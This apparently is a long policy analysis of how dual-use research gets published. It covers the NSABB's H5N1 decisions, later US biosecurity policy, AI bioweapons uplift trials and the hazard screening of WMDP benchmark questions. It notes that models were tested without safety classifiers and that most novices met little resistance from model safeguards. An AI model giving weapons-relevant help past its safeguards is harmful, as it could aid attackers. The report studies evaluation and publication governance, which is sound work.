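The board favored openness by default, with two exceptions. Members would restrict information if someone could directly misuse it to cause significant harm in the near term, or if the risk was so great that "no amount of potential benefits" could justify it. In March, members applied this test to Fouchier's revised paper and disagreed about nearly every part of it.

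| Question | The majority | The minority |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone soon misuse the paper? | Probably not, because the viruses it described did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air | Yes, because the viruses appeared to spread and to be as dangerous as the original strain |
| Would the data help surveillance? | Knowing the mutations might help laboratories judge which strains in birds, pigs and people to worry about | Viruses in nature might evolve differently, and attention to these mutations could distract from more important ones |
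| Could health agencies act on the data? | The data might guide vaccine stockpiles and the choice of vaccine strains | Existing surveillance was too weak to catch a dangerous virus before it spread, so the benefits would not come soon |
| What would secrecy cost? | Other countries might see the United States as withholding useful health information, and cooperate less | Cooperation mattered, but that did not make this paper safe |

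The disagreement about misuse was the most serious because it concerned a fact, how dangerous the viruses in the manuscript were, rather than values such as how much risk to accept for the sake of science. Eighteen people could not agree on that fact even though they had the full manuscript, a chance to question its author and a classified briefing.

Surveillance mattered more in the board's reversal than in its December advice. CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* reported that new evidence about the mutations' value for public health had helped sway the board, though the board's first statement gave no details. The later findings were more specific about the possible uses, but the majority conceded that scientists still had to validate those uses.

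The worry about cooperation also had a recent precedent. In 2007 Indonesia had stopped sending most of its H5N1 samples to the WHO's laboratories, because companies elsewhere could use them to develop vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. Countries did not agree on a new framework for sharing viruses and benefits until May 2011. If the United States had withheld the results from countries where the virus was circulating, it would have reopened the dispute within a year of that agreement.

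It is hard to say which of these considerations mattered most, because between December and March the manuscripts became clearer, the WHO meeting put pressure on the board, and members received new evidence about both the benefits and the threat. Some of that evidence is classified, so the public cannot judge it. Citing the reversal as proof that the December advice was wrong assumes that the members would have decided differently in December with the same papers.

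### Why redaction failed

Under the December advice, the journals would remove the details and somebody would have to give the full text to the health officials and flu laboratories that needed it. This second step never happened. No system for it existed, and the participants in Geneva decided that nobody could build one quickly enough for these papers, given the number of countries involved and the lack of an agreed body to choose the recipients.

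US law made the task harder. Export controls restrict the transfer of some technical information to foreigners, but exempt research that scientists publish openly or intend to publish. Restricting part of a paper can remove the exemption for that part, and sending it to a laboratory in Vietnam or Egypt may then require a licence. The Freedom of Information Act lets people request documents from federal agencies, so an agency that held the full papers for distribution might have had to release them to anyone who asked. The act has exemptions, but none clearly fitted an unclassified scientific paper.

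The Dutch government also held that sending the unredacted version of Fouchier's paper to *Science* was an export of sensitive technology. Fouchier applied for an export licence under protest and received it in April 2012. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013, but an appeals court later annulled that ruling on procedural grounds. *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Philip Campbell, welcomed the board's vote but said publication was still "subject to any outstanding regulatory or legal issues", according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*.

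The redaction also came late. Fouchier had described his findings at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and editors and referees already had copies of the papers. The NSABB itself wrote that scientists should identify dual-use problems early in the research rather than when a manuscript is ready for publication.

Even with a good channel for sharing the withheld details, these papers would have been hard to redact, because laboratories needed to know the dangerous mutations to watch for them. An uplift study is easier to redact because few people need its scoring rubric, and they are mostly evaluators and government specialists who want to check the result. Sharing it with a few dozen vetted readers might be enough, whereas the details of the H5N1 papers would have had to reach public health laboratories in many countries.

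All 18 voting members agreed in March on the need for a way to share sensitive findings with selected people. The majority expected more research requiring one to appear "in the very near future" and urged the government to move quickly. A working system of tiered access came more than a decade later, with Microsoft's protein-design study.

The lack of a channel for restricted sharing probably affected the vote as well. Because redaction was impractical, a member who thought the details too dangerous for the public but useful to health agencies had no good option: a yes vote would release them to everyone, and a no vote would in practice keep them from the agencies too. A board can't sensibly recommend intermediate levels of access that don't exist, so a board for AI uplift studies would need a tier of access for vetted readers before it reviewed its first draft.

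### Osterholm's complaint and the reply

Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, voted for Kawaoka's paper and against Fouchier's. On 12 April 2012 he sent a letter to Amy Patterson, NIH's associate director for science policy, and copied it to the rest of the board. He wrote that the agenda and speakers for the March meeting were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", according to CIDRAP's *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision*. Osterholm directs CIDRAP, the research centre whose news service published the article, but other outlets quoted the same letter.

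His most specific charge, CTV News reported, was that speakers told the board how valuable the mutations would be for spotting dangerous viruses in the wild, but nobody briefed it on how well existing surveillance worked or on the chances of catching such a virus in time. The surveillance benefit was central to the majority's case, and a list of mutations to watch for is much less valuable if laboratories collect few samples and take months to analyse them.

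Patterson rejected the accusation in a long, point-by-point reply. According to CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), she wrote that some of his claims rested partly on misunderstandings, and that he had not commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance. Both points weaken the suggestion of a deliberate plot, but they don't settle whether the agenda was balanced, since a busy member might notice a gap in a draft only during the meeting.

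The board's findings partly support each side. The minority's doubts about surveillance appear there in detail, so the members had heard that argument by the end. The meeting included security experts as well as flu scientists and journal editors. But a colleague's argument in discussion carries less weight than an expert's prepared briefing with data, and the members who were unsure would have benefited most from such a briefing.

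No one can know whether a different agenda would have changed the result. If all 18 members still voted, four of the twelve who supported publication would have had to switch to produce a majority against it. Osterholm's complaint still matters for the design of other boards, because whoever chooses the speakers influences the members by deciding which facts they hear, even without a vote or a say in appointments. In 2012 an NIH office chose the speakers, and NIH had funded both studies. For an uplift study, the AI developer could choose them, unless the board sets its own agenda and asks someone to present the case against whatever the sponsor prefers.

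### Two decisions on botulinum toxin

Journal editors have also made such decisions directly with officials. In 2005 Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University submitted a paper to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that modeled a deliberate contamination of the US milk supply with botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known. They wanted to show which safeguards would save the most lives. A senior official at the health department called the paper a road map for terrorists and asked the journal not to publish it.

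The journal delayed the paper while the academy's leaders met government representatives to hear their concerns, then published it. Bruce Alberts, the academy's president, explained in an editorial that the important technical information was already public and that the analysis could help protect the food supply. The first reason is weaker than it sounds, because collecting public facts into a model of an attack can create an attention hazard. The second is stronger, because dairies and regulators could act on the paper's advice and were too numerous and scattered for a confidential briefing to reach them all.

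The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* took a different course in 2013, when researchers at the California Department of Public Health reported a strain of bacteria that seemed to make a new type of botulinum toxin. No existing antitoxin appeared to work against it. After consulting federal agencies, the editors let the researchers describe the discovery but withhold the toxin's genetic sequence until a treatment was available.

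This redaction was much easier than the one the NSABB had proposed, because the sequence was a single item and doctors could learn of the new strain without it. The researchers also set a condition for releasing it. They had withheld the sequence because they believed no existing antitoxin neutralized the toxin, but later tests by scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and elsewhere found that one did. Withholding the sequence had made it harder for outsiders to check the original claim and find the error.

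An uplift study could have the same problem. Suppose a team reports that a chatbot gives novices dangerous help and withholds the transcripts for that reason. If the help was wrong or useless, other researchers would need the transcripts to find out. A board that restricts such evidence should therefore give it promptly to at least one independent group that can test the claim.

### The board after 2012

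The NSABB never again had such a prominent role in deciding what a journal should print. In July 2014, during a series of accidents at federal laboratories, officials dismissed 11 of its 23 members by email on a Sunday night. Two of them told Reuters that the message came without warning (Begley and Morgan, 2014). Whatever the officials' reasons, replacing nearly half of an independent board so abruptly might make future members hesitate to give unwelcome advice.

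The government turned the board towards general policy. From October 2014 the board advised on which experiments that make pathogens more dangerous should receive funding, and in March 2023 it published a proposal for a broader system of oversight. A new federal policy followed in 2024. Under its 2024 charter, the board's main duty is to advise on the oversight of biomedical research, for example by reviewing the policies and frameworks that agencies use to manage the research's risks. The charter doesn't mention manuscripts, though the health secretary could still refer an individual paper to the board.

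The board's most recent assignment is closely related to uplift studies. The government asked it to recommend ways to limit the risks of computational biology, including information hazards from published work. The assignment also covers tests of whether AI models can help with dangerous biological tasks, and "structured access" to hazardous models and data. The board met online on 21 November 2024 to review a new charge, in a meeting scheduled for one hour (Federal Register, 2024).

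That was still the latest meeting on NIH's page in September 2026, and the page listed no report from the assignment. It named only five voting members of the 25 permitted. A majority of the appointed members makes a quorum, so three people could hold a valid meeting and two could decide a vote. The 2012 board had 18 votes and still disagreed about the basic facts of one paper. The charter on the page dated from April 2024 and was due to expire after two years unless the government renewed it.

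The health department ended 75 of its advisory committees in 2025, 49 of them at NIH, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen. The NSABB was not among them, possibly because federal law requires it to exist, but officials can still leave its seats empty or choose not to ask for its advice.

### US policy since May 2025

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety and security of biological research. The 2024 policy was due to take effect the next day, and universities had prepared for it. The order required the White House science office to revise or replace that policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also called for an end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a biological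 agent more dangerous in specified ways.

The deadline passed in September 2025 with no new policy (Reason, 2025). The replacement is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), citing three former officials, reported that at times nobody at the White House had worked solely on biosecurity. A revised policy on screening buyers of synthetic DNA was due in August 2025 and had still not appeared a year later. Without that screening, a publication board would have one fewer safeguard to rely on.

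*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the 2024 policy and the older rules behind it. It requires federal funding agencies to set up a single new "independent third-party review body" of experts to examine proposals that might turn into prohibited research. It doesn't mention the NSABB. The new body's members will be officials and specialists in fields such as microbiology, ethics, cybersecurity and law enforcement. They must have no conflicts of interest, and the government will publish their names. The body should normally give its recommendation within 90 days, and it will report publicly on its recommendations every year.

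This design is in some respects better than the NSABB's. The body reviews research before it begins, as the NSABB had urged in 2012, and annual reports would let outsiders look for patterns in its advice. But the agencies that fund the research also set up the body, and officials can be full members, whereas government representatives on the NSABB have no vote. The policy gave agencies 90 days, until October 2026, to establish the body. As of September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* kept all research that might fall under the ban on hold until NIH issued its own requirements.

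The new body will advise on funding, not publication. The policy relies on journals for the latter, saying they "should consider" procedures for reviewing papers on potentially dangerous research. Editors could review such papers more strictly than usual, and authors must describe their precautions if a journal asks. Some projects may also have to notify a journal before submitting a manuscript. No federal body has to read the finished paper, and the policy does not create the channel for sharing a restricted version that the NSABB had asked for 14 years earlier.

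Under the policy, research counts as dangerous only if it could have "significant negative societal consequences", which can include an information hazard. A reviewer could therefore object to a project partly because of what its results would reveal. Critics think the definitions are too broad. The American Society for Microbiology said the policy would impede the country's ability to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

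The policy treats AI more lightly. It allows purely computational research, even to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern. The ban can apply once scientists plan to make such an agent. The White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments involving both AI and biology, but Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) pointed out that the policy doesn't call for a ban on using AI in hazardous projects.

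In a separate project, a National Academies committee is examining safeguards for computational biology at the publication stage. It is to consider how existing dual-use rules and newer work on AI safety could apply when researchers release models and data.

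## Bioweapons-related uplift trials, 2024–2026: who decided what was published

Between January 2024 and November 2026, companies, research institutes and a US national laboratory published trials on whether AI helps people with steps towards a biological weapon. In most cases the researchers decided themselves what was safe to publish, or left no clear record of who decided. The exception is Active Site, a research nonprofit in Massachusetts, which had an outside board authorize publication of its 2025 laboratory trial.

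### Two studies from January 2024

For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), RAND randomly assigned 15 red teams, groups that play the part of an attacker, to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model. Experts then rated how viable the plans were. The ratings did not differ significantly between the two conditions (p = 0.64), according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues list an uplift ratio of 0.94, which means the teams with AI scored slightly worse.

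OpenAI's study, published the same month, had 100 participants, half biologists with doctorates and half students. They answered research questions about creating a biological threat, with or without GPT-4. The uplift ratio was 1.15, again not significant, and OpenAI concluded that the model gave at most mild uplift. On a ten-point accuracy scale, biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher.

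These results are now mainly of historical interest, since RAND tested models from the summer of 2023. They were also weak evidence at the time, because with four to six teams in each condition, RAND could have detected only a very large effect.

RAND's researchers called their models A and B, so later readers were unsure which models the study had tested. Gupta and colleagues describe the study as a test of GPT-4, but nobody can confirm that from the labels. OpenAI chose to name its model and share data, even though it was testing its own product.

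These later accounts do not describe either study's hazard review, if it had one. Vaccaro and colleagues' table of earlier evaluations has columns for the task, design, sample, scoring, results and data, but none for who decided what was safe to publish.

### Ten volunteers at Los Alamos

Both 2024 studies tested planning on paper. In December 2025, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government nuclear weapons laboratory, published a pilot that tested practical skill. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes how ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, which took about three days. Five volunteers used the internet, and the other five also had OpenAI's o1 model.

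The paper includes a table of what each volunteer achieved on each day, so readers can work out the uplift in several ways.

| Measure of success | Internet only | Internet and AI | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished all three days at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3.0 |
| Finished all three days within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1.3 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.5 |

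A summary could have reported any of these ratios accurately. In the text, the researchers write that one more person in the internet group succeeded at the second attempt, but the individual results in the table show two. The error hardly matters in a pilot for which they claim no statistical significance, but readers could find it only because the researchers published every volunteer's results.

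The laboratory's human subjects board approved the study. The paper documents no review of what publishing it might reveal, and there was little to review, because the product was harmless and the procedure is common in biology. Staff also helped volunteers who got stuck, so even the internet group's results don't show what novices can do alone.

The researchers doubt that future trials can rely on statistical significance, and recommend recording the number and type of mistakes that people make at each stage. These records would help explain how AI changes people's work, but for a procedure closer to a weapon, they would also be a log of common errors, which is among the most hazardous parts of a write-up. The pilot's observations were safer to publish. For example, an early version of the AI assistant kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none.

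### A board that authorized publication

The Active Site trial, whose results the Forecasting Research Institute had asked experts and superforecasters to predict, was much larger. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 novices worked in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests.

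Participants attempted five tasks. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 people without it (6.6%). The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

This null result is compatible with either a large drop or a large rise in success, since the 95% confidence interval for the uplift ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

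The intermediate results suggest that AI helped modestly, which the headline alone doesn't show. At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group than in the internet group reached the step. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group. In a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, the estimated uplift on a typical task was about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

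The trial's advisory board is the closest documented match to Expert A's proposal. It included experts in biosecurity, virology and national security. According to Hong and colleagues, its members advised on the study's design, assessed the ethical risks of publishing and "authorized publication". The board therefore combined the role Expert A wanted with the one McCaslin and colleagues recommended, which was to advise before and during a study. An institutional review board and a biosafety committee approved the protocol separately.

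The trial and the proposal involved some of the same people. Two of the trial's researchers, Shen Zhou Hong and Xavier Roberts-Gaal, also co-wrote the interview study that published Expert A's idea. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, had co-written McCaslin and colleagues' standard. The trial shows that a board is workable, but because of this overlap it offers little evidence of demand for one elsewhere.

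Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* names the board's ten members, which lets outsiders look for conflicts of interest. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the board: Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the three companies that made the models. Hong and colleagues write that funders had no authority over the trial's design or implementation, but that statement doesn't cover publication, in which the funders' representatives had a say.

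There is no sign that the industry's representative softened the paper, which reports both the favourable null result and the less favourable intermediate ones, and warns against treating the trial as a worst-case estimate. But the paper doesn't give the board's voting rule, say whether the board asked for changes, or explain what would have happened if it had refused. Two votes out of ten would seldom decide a majority vote, but under a unanimity rule either funder could have blocked the paper. A one-paragraph description of the board's procedure would have answered these questions without revealing anything dangerous.

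The board's decision was probably easier than it would have been for a more realistic trial. The researchers had made the tasks biologically unconnected, so that work on one task did not contribute to a hazardous product in another. This allowed them to publish the success criteria and detailed results for each step. But the design also made the trial less realistic, because participants never combined the steps into one process and didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. The trial therefore doesn't show whether a novice could do the whole job.

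Active Site published its registered plans, analysis code and randomization program. The paper's data statement doesn't list the participants' conversations with the AI models or their laboratory notebooks, and gives no reason for leaving them out. Either privacy or security could explain the omission. Without these records, outsiders could see how often people failed but could not investigate why.

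### A large gain on computer-based tasks

A second trial appeared in the same month, February 2026, with a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, the longest of which took up to 13 hours. The researchers, mostly from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, reported that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone. The novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four problem sets for which the researchers had expert results.

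The paper gives enough detail to show that "4.16 times" is an odds ratio. The researchers also write that AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a ratio of roughly 3.4. Odds compare successes with failures, so a 5% success rate means odds of 5 to 95, and 17% means 17 to 83. Dividing the second by the first gives about 3.9, and the remaining difference from 4.16 could come from rounding. The gain is large by either measure, but a policymaker who compares 4.16 with ratios of success rates from other trials will overestimate the gain.

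The figure of 57 participants can also mislead, because much of the result comes from ten people who answered many questions. These ten, who had backgrounds such as film, English and psychology, did the written and multiple-choice tests, switching between conditions from task to task. The other 47 typically did one programming task each.

Zhang and colleagues judged the hazard of publication themselves. In a statement at the end of the main text, they call their finding an attention hazard, in Bostrom's sense, because readers learn from it that AI can stand in for expertise. They argue that hiding the finding would leave people who could respond to the risk unaware of it. They omitted operational detail and reported combined results, citing a principle of "informed openness" with a reference to the NSABB's 2023 proposal. Neither the statement nor the ethics appendix mentions an outside reviewer.

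Their reasoning is sound but incomplete, and a board might well have reached the same decision. It might also have questioned publishing one of the paper's more useful findings for an attacker. Almost 90% of the participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. Developers and governments need to know this, but it might also help an attacker who had assumed the models would refuse. An outside reviewer could have asked whether the developers had been told before publication and had time to respond.

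Zhang and colleagues also kept some test questions secret, partly because a test no longer measures what a novice can work out once its answers are public. A few participants found questions from two public tests posted in full on the internet, and the researchers stopped using one of those tests early. Boards should separate this reason for secrecy from information hazards, because retiring a test ends the need to protect it but doesn't make a dangerous answer safe to publish.

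For its trial of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear planning, which Gupta and colleagues published in July 2026, Amazon brought outside experts from the firm Nemesys Insights into the team. One group of non-experts planned with the internet alone and another with AI, while a third planned without AI on the first day and revised with it on the second. Specialists then scored the plans without knowing which group had produced them. The researchers confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain.

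The Nemesys specialists are co-authors of Amazon's paper. Their knowledge can improve the tasks and help the team spot dangerous details, but they are not an independent check on publication because they share the credit for it. The paper includes the scoring categories and an abbreviated sample of the scorers' instructions, so readers can see what the specialists measured without receiving a full description of a good attack plan.

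### What the Active Site transcripts added

In the two trials of February 2026, novices with AI did much better on a computer but hardly better in a laboratory. A lack of tacit knowledge may have explained the difference. In November 2026 researchers from SecureBio and RAND tested that explanation with records that weren't public. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak et al., 2026) describes how they reconstructed what Active Site's participants had done, using the participants' conversations with the models, notebooks and requests for materials.

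They concentrated on the DNA assembly task. Before starting work at the bench, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and pick a suitable method for joining them. Participants could make both choices at a computer.

In the original analysis, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, and 56 of them requested the correct ones. Only 12 produced the right DNA. It looked as though 44 people had known what to do but failed at the lab work.

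The records, however, showed that many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of them correct, and later used the wrong ones. On their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded at the bench, and 12 of them did. The success rate for the practical step was therefore about 41%, not the 21% the original coding implied.

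The transcripts also showed that the models often gave wrong advice and handled poorly written questions badly. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the important mistakes. Whether the null result would hold for newer models therefore depends on what held participants back. Better models might add little if the main obstacle was poor manual skill, but a repeat of the trial could find much more uplift if bad advice was a large part of the problem.

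The reanalysis doesn't show that practical skill is unimportant. The 29 people who made the right choices may also have been more careful at the bench, so even with perfect advice, fewer than 41% of the other 31 might have completed the task. If the other 31 had matched that rate, about 25 people in total would have completed it instead of 12, but Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know how those 31 would have done.

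Even then, the trial's main result might not have changed much. Only 18% of the AI group produced the virus, a separate core task for which the researchers supplied the DNA. Unless better assembly advice had also left people more time for virus production, at most 18% could have completed all three core tasks. That is well above the actual 5%, but most of the group would still have failed.

The original researchers, Hong and colleagues, did notice part of the problem. They reported that the models frequently produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. But their count of 56 correct requests did not show how many people had acted on a wrong choice. Readers of the paper could not find this out, because it required comparing each person's requests with their notebook.

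The episode is good evidence for sharing sensitive records with a small group, because outsiders corrected an important measure and nobody had to post the transcripts online. Several interviewees in the study by Paskov and colleagues had pointed out that AI trials leave unusually rich logs, which researchers can use to check afterwards what participants did. Such checks need no new participants or laboratory time.

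However, the people who received the transcripts already had ties to the trial. Hong and colleagues thank SecureBio and RAND for helping to design and run it. They name Jon Sanders, one of the reanalysis's four writers, among the SecureBio staff who helped, and thank another, Nelly Mak, for comments on the draft. These ties probably made it easier to share the records and to interpret them. But the paper's data statement doesn't explain how a sceptical researcher without such ties could request the transcripts. The board that authorized publication could have set up a process for requests at the same time.

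The correction was also slow, coming almost nine months after the paper and more than 14 months after the last laboratory session. By then, some people had cited the null result as confirmation that tacit knowledge protects against misuse, and companies had released better models. If an independent group had received the transcripts before publication, readers would first have seen an explanation that had already passed a check.

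### The details that developers leave out

Most trials have had much less scrutiny than Active Site's. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of whether AI models help people with harmful tasks, eight of them by AI developers. They drew up the list in January 2026, before the Active Site paper appeared.

| Evaluation | Task | Participants | Uplift ratio | Data shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
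| RAND | Plan a biological attack | 15 teams | 0.94 | No |
| OpenAI | Research questions on biological threats | 100 | 1.15 | Yes |
| Meta, Llama 3 | Plan a chemical or biological attack | Not given | Not given | No |
| Meta, Llama 3 | Cybersecurity challenge | 62 | Not given | No |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Plan to acquire bioweapons | Not given | 2.1 | No |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Plan to acquire bioweapons | Not given | 2.5 and 1.7 | No |
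| Anthropic, scaling policy | Questions relevant to weapons risks | 30 | Not given | No |
| Anthropic, safeguards report | Acquire an infectious virus | 24 | Not given | No |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | Reconstruct a virus | Not given | 1.97 | No |

Four of the nine studies give no sample size, and only one shares data. Four, including one of those with no sample size, report that a difference was not significant without giving the size of the difference. Only the RAND and OpenAI studies, the two oldest on the list, provide both a sample size and an uplift ratio. Developers have run more of these trials since January 2024, but by this measure they haven't documented them better.

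A missing sample size can make a result impossible to interpret. Suppose 3 of 10 people succeed without AI and 5 of 10 succeed with it. The uplift ratio is about 1.7, but chance could easily explain the difference. With 30 of 100 and 50 of 100, the ratio is the same, but chance is a very unlikely explanation. Anthropic's figure for Claude Sonnet 4 was also 1.7, and it was not statistically significant. Without the number of participants, readers can't tell whether that result is reassuring or the trial was too small to detect uplift.

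A related problem is that the uplift measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet differed between two reports. In the model's own report, it gave a significant uplift of 2.1 on planning to acquire bioweapons. In the report on its successors, where it served as a comparison, its uplift was 1.5 and not significant on what Vaccaro and colleagues describe as the same task. The participants or scoring may have differed, or the first result may have been partly luck. How far to trust the later figures depends on which explanation is right.

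Reports also often leave out the time limit, as one interviewee complained to Paskov and colleagues. Active Site's participants had up to 156 hours and could retry a failed task as often as they liked. A trial that stopped after an afternoon would have recorded almost everyone as a failure, with or without AI.

Information hazards can't justify most of these omissions. An attacker learns nothing useful from the fact that a trial had 24 participants, or that they worked for two days. A developer may have commercial reasons to keep such facts private, or may not have thought to include them. A board could therefore help by requiring disclosure as well as restricting it. If its members had to sign a short statement that the published report included the sample size, time allowed, comparison group and effect size, a developer would find it harder to present an ordinary omission as a security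 measure.

Vaccaro and colleagues add a stricter standard for trials that find no difference. They recommend that researchers choose in advance the smallest effect that would worry them, recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it, and test whether the result is small enough to count as safe. They recommend this because they consider missing a dangerous model worse than a false alarm. Readers can't check whether a trial came close to that standard if its report omits the sample size.

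### When the material is already public

Rubrics and transcripts can contain technical detail, so deciding whether to publish them is harder than it is for sample sizes. Supporters of fuller publication can argue that withholding them gives very little protection, since the underlying facts are already in textbooks, journals and videos.

The trials give this argument some support. Five people in Active Site's internet group completed all the core tasks without AI, and three of the five in the Los Alamos internet group finished within two attempts. Both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. If people in a trial did no better with AI than with the internet alone, it is also harder to claim that the AI's answers are too dangerous to show anyone.

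Collecting and checking public facts is itself a form of help. Gupta and colleagues worry about AI models partly because a model may reduce the time and skill a non-expert needs to "transform dispersed information into a coherent plan of action". If a chatbot that does this gives uplift, so does a published document that does it. An uplift trial with an internet control group makes sense only if selecting and organizing public information might matter, so a research team that runs one can't easily deny that possibility when it publishes the rubric.

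Active Site's DNA task shows how much it can help to have an expert check an answer. The participants had the sequences of all 17 pieces, the internet and several of the best AI models of the time, yet 27 of the 60 who requested materials used the wrong pieces in their last attempt. They had all the facts they needed but didn't know which answer was right, and an expert could have told them in one line. That line was harmless in this trial, and Rodriguez and colleagues printed the answer in their article, but in a trial of a dangerous procedure it might be the most hazardous sentence in the file.

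The same reasoning applies to transcripts. A raw conversation full of confident mistakes may do an attacker little good, since a novice can't tell which parts to trust. Zhang and colleagues concluded that plausible but wrong answers might deter misuse better than refusals, because people waste effort on them. Once an expert has marked the errors, the transcript becomes much more useful to science but also more dangerous. For a hazardous task, a board might therefore let more people see the raw transcripts than the corrected ones, provided the prompts don't reveal a way around a model's safeguards.

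The argument that information is already public therefore holds for only some items. If a standard manual already contains the same procedure in the same order, with the same level of checking, leaving it out of a trial's appendix achieves little. If the facts are scattered across a hundred papers and the research team was the first to select and verify them, the team has created something new. A search engine can show whether each fact is public, but only someone who knows the field can judge whether anyone had already put them together.

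## Expert screening of dangerous test questions

Researchers can test an AI model without human volunteers by using a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key. A benchmark costs less than an uplift study, and researchers can repeat it with every new model. In a dangerous field, though, the answer key poses the same problem as an uplift study's scoring rubric, and the team writing the benchmark has to judge whether each of hundreds or thousands of questions is safe to publish.

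Anyone can download the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark from March 2024, but only approved organizations can get the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from April 2025. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and SecureBio worked on both, so the difference in access probably had more to do with the questions than with how cautious the organizations were.

### Questions next to the dangerous ones

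By early 2024 several AI developers were testing their models for weapons-related knowledge but kept many of the details private. In *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), Li, Pan and colleagues argued that this secrecy held back outside research on safer models. They wanted a public test for developing "unlearning" methods, which remove particular knowledge from a trained model. Publishing questions about the most dangerous knowledge would have spread it, so they wrote proxy questions about less sensitive knowledge that tends to go with it.

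A proxy can be a precursor, a neighbor or a component of the dangerous knowledge. Suppose someone wants to know whether a chatbot could help forge banknotes, but doesn't want to publish a forger's manual. They could ask how printing from engraved plates works, which a forger has to learn first (a precursor). They could ask how printers protect concert tickets, a less sensitive part of the same trade (a neighbor), or why some inks change color, one of several things a forger needs to know (a component). A chatbot that fails all three probably can't help much with forgery, but one that passes might still be unable to combine the information. Li and colleagues apply the same reasoning to low and high WMDP scores.

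Before anyone wrote questions for the WMDP benchmark, outside biosecurity experts advised on which areas of biology to cover, and the team left out areas it thought too sensitive to list in public. The final set has 1,273 questions on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity, all multiple-choice with four options.

### How the filter worked

Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000. Li and colleagues describe one check for quality and three for hazard.

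| Check | Who did it | Which questions | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | At least two experts from different organizations | All | They checked that each question was sound |
| Flagging | Domain experts, each using their own view of the risks | All | The team dropped every flagged question at once |
| Cross-check | Two additional domain experts for each question | Biology and chemistry | They judged whether the question was sensitive; Li and colleagues give no rule for a split |
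| Legal review | The team, with outside lawyers | The whole set | They assessed it against US export controls on arms and dual-use technology |

At the flagging stage, one expert's doubt was enough to remove a question. The experts had no shared checklist, which probably made their decisions less consistent. But experts who worry about different things are less likely to all overlook the same dangerous question.

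The lack of a rule for handling disagreements in the cross-check matters more. Suppose each of the two reviewers independently has a 10% chance of misjudging any question. If one objection removes a question, 1% of dangerous questions get through and the filter removes 19% of safe ones. If removal requires both reviewers to object, 19% of dangerous questions get through and the filter removes 1% of safe ones.

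For test questions, the first rule is clearly better. Losing a fifth of the safe questions matters little, because the writers can usually replace one question with another on the same topic. But a board that vetoes an uplift study's main result cannot replace it. Li and colleagues may well have let one reviewer's objection decide in the cross-check too, since they did so when experts flagged questions.

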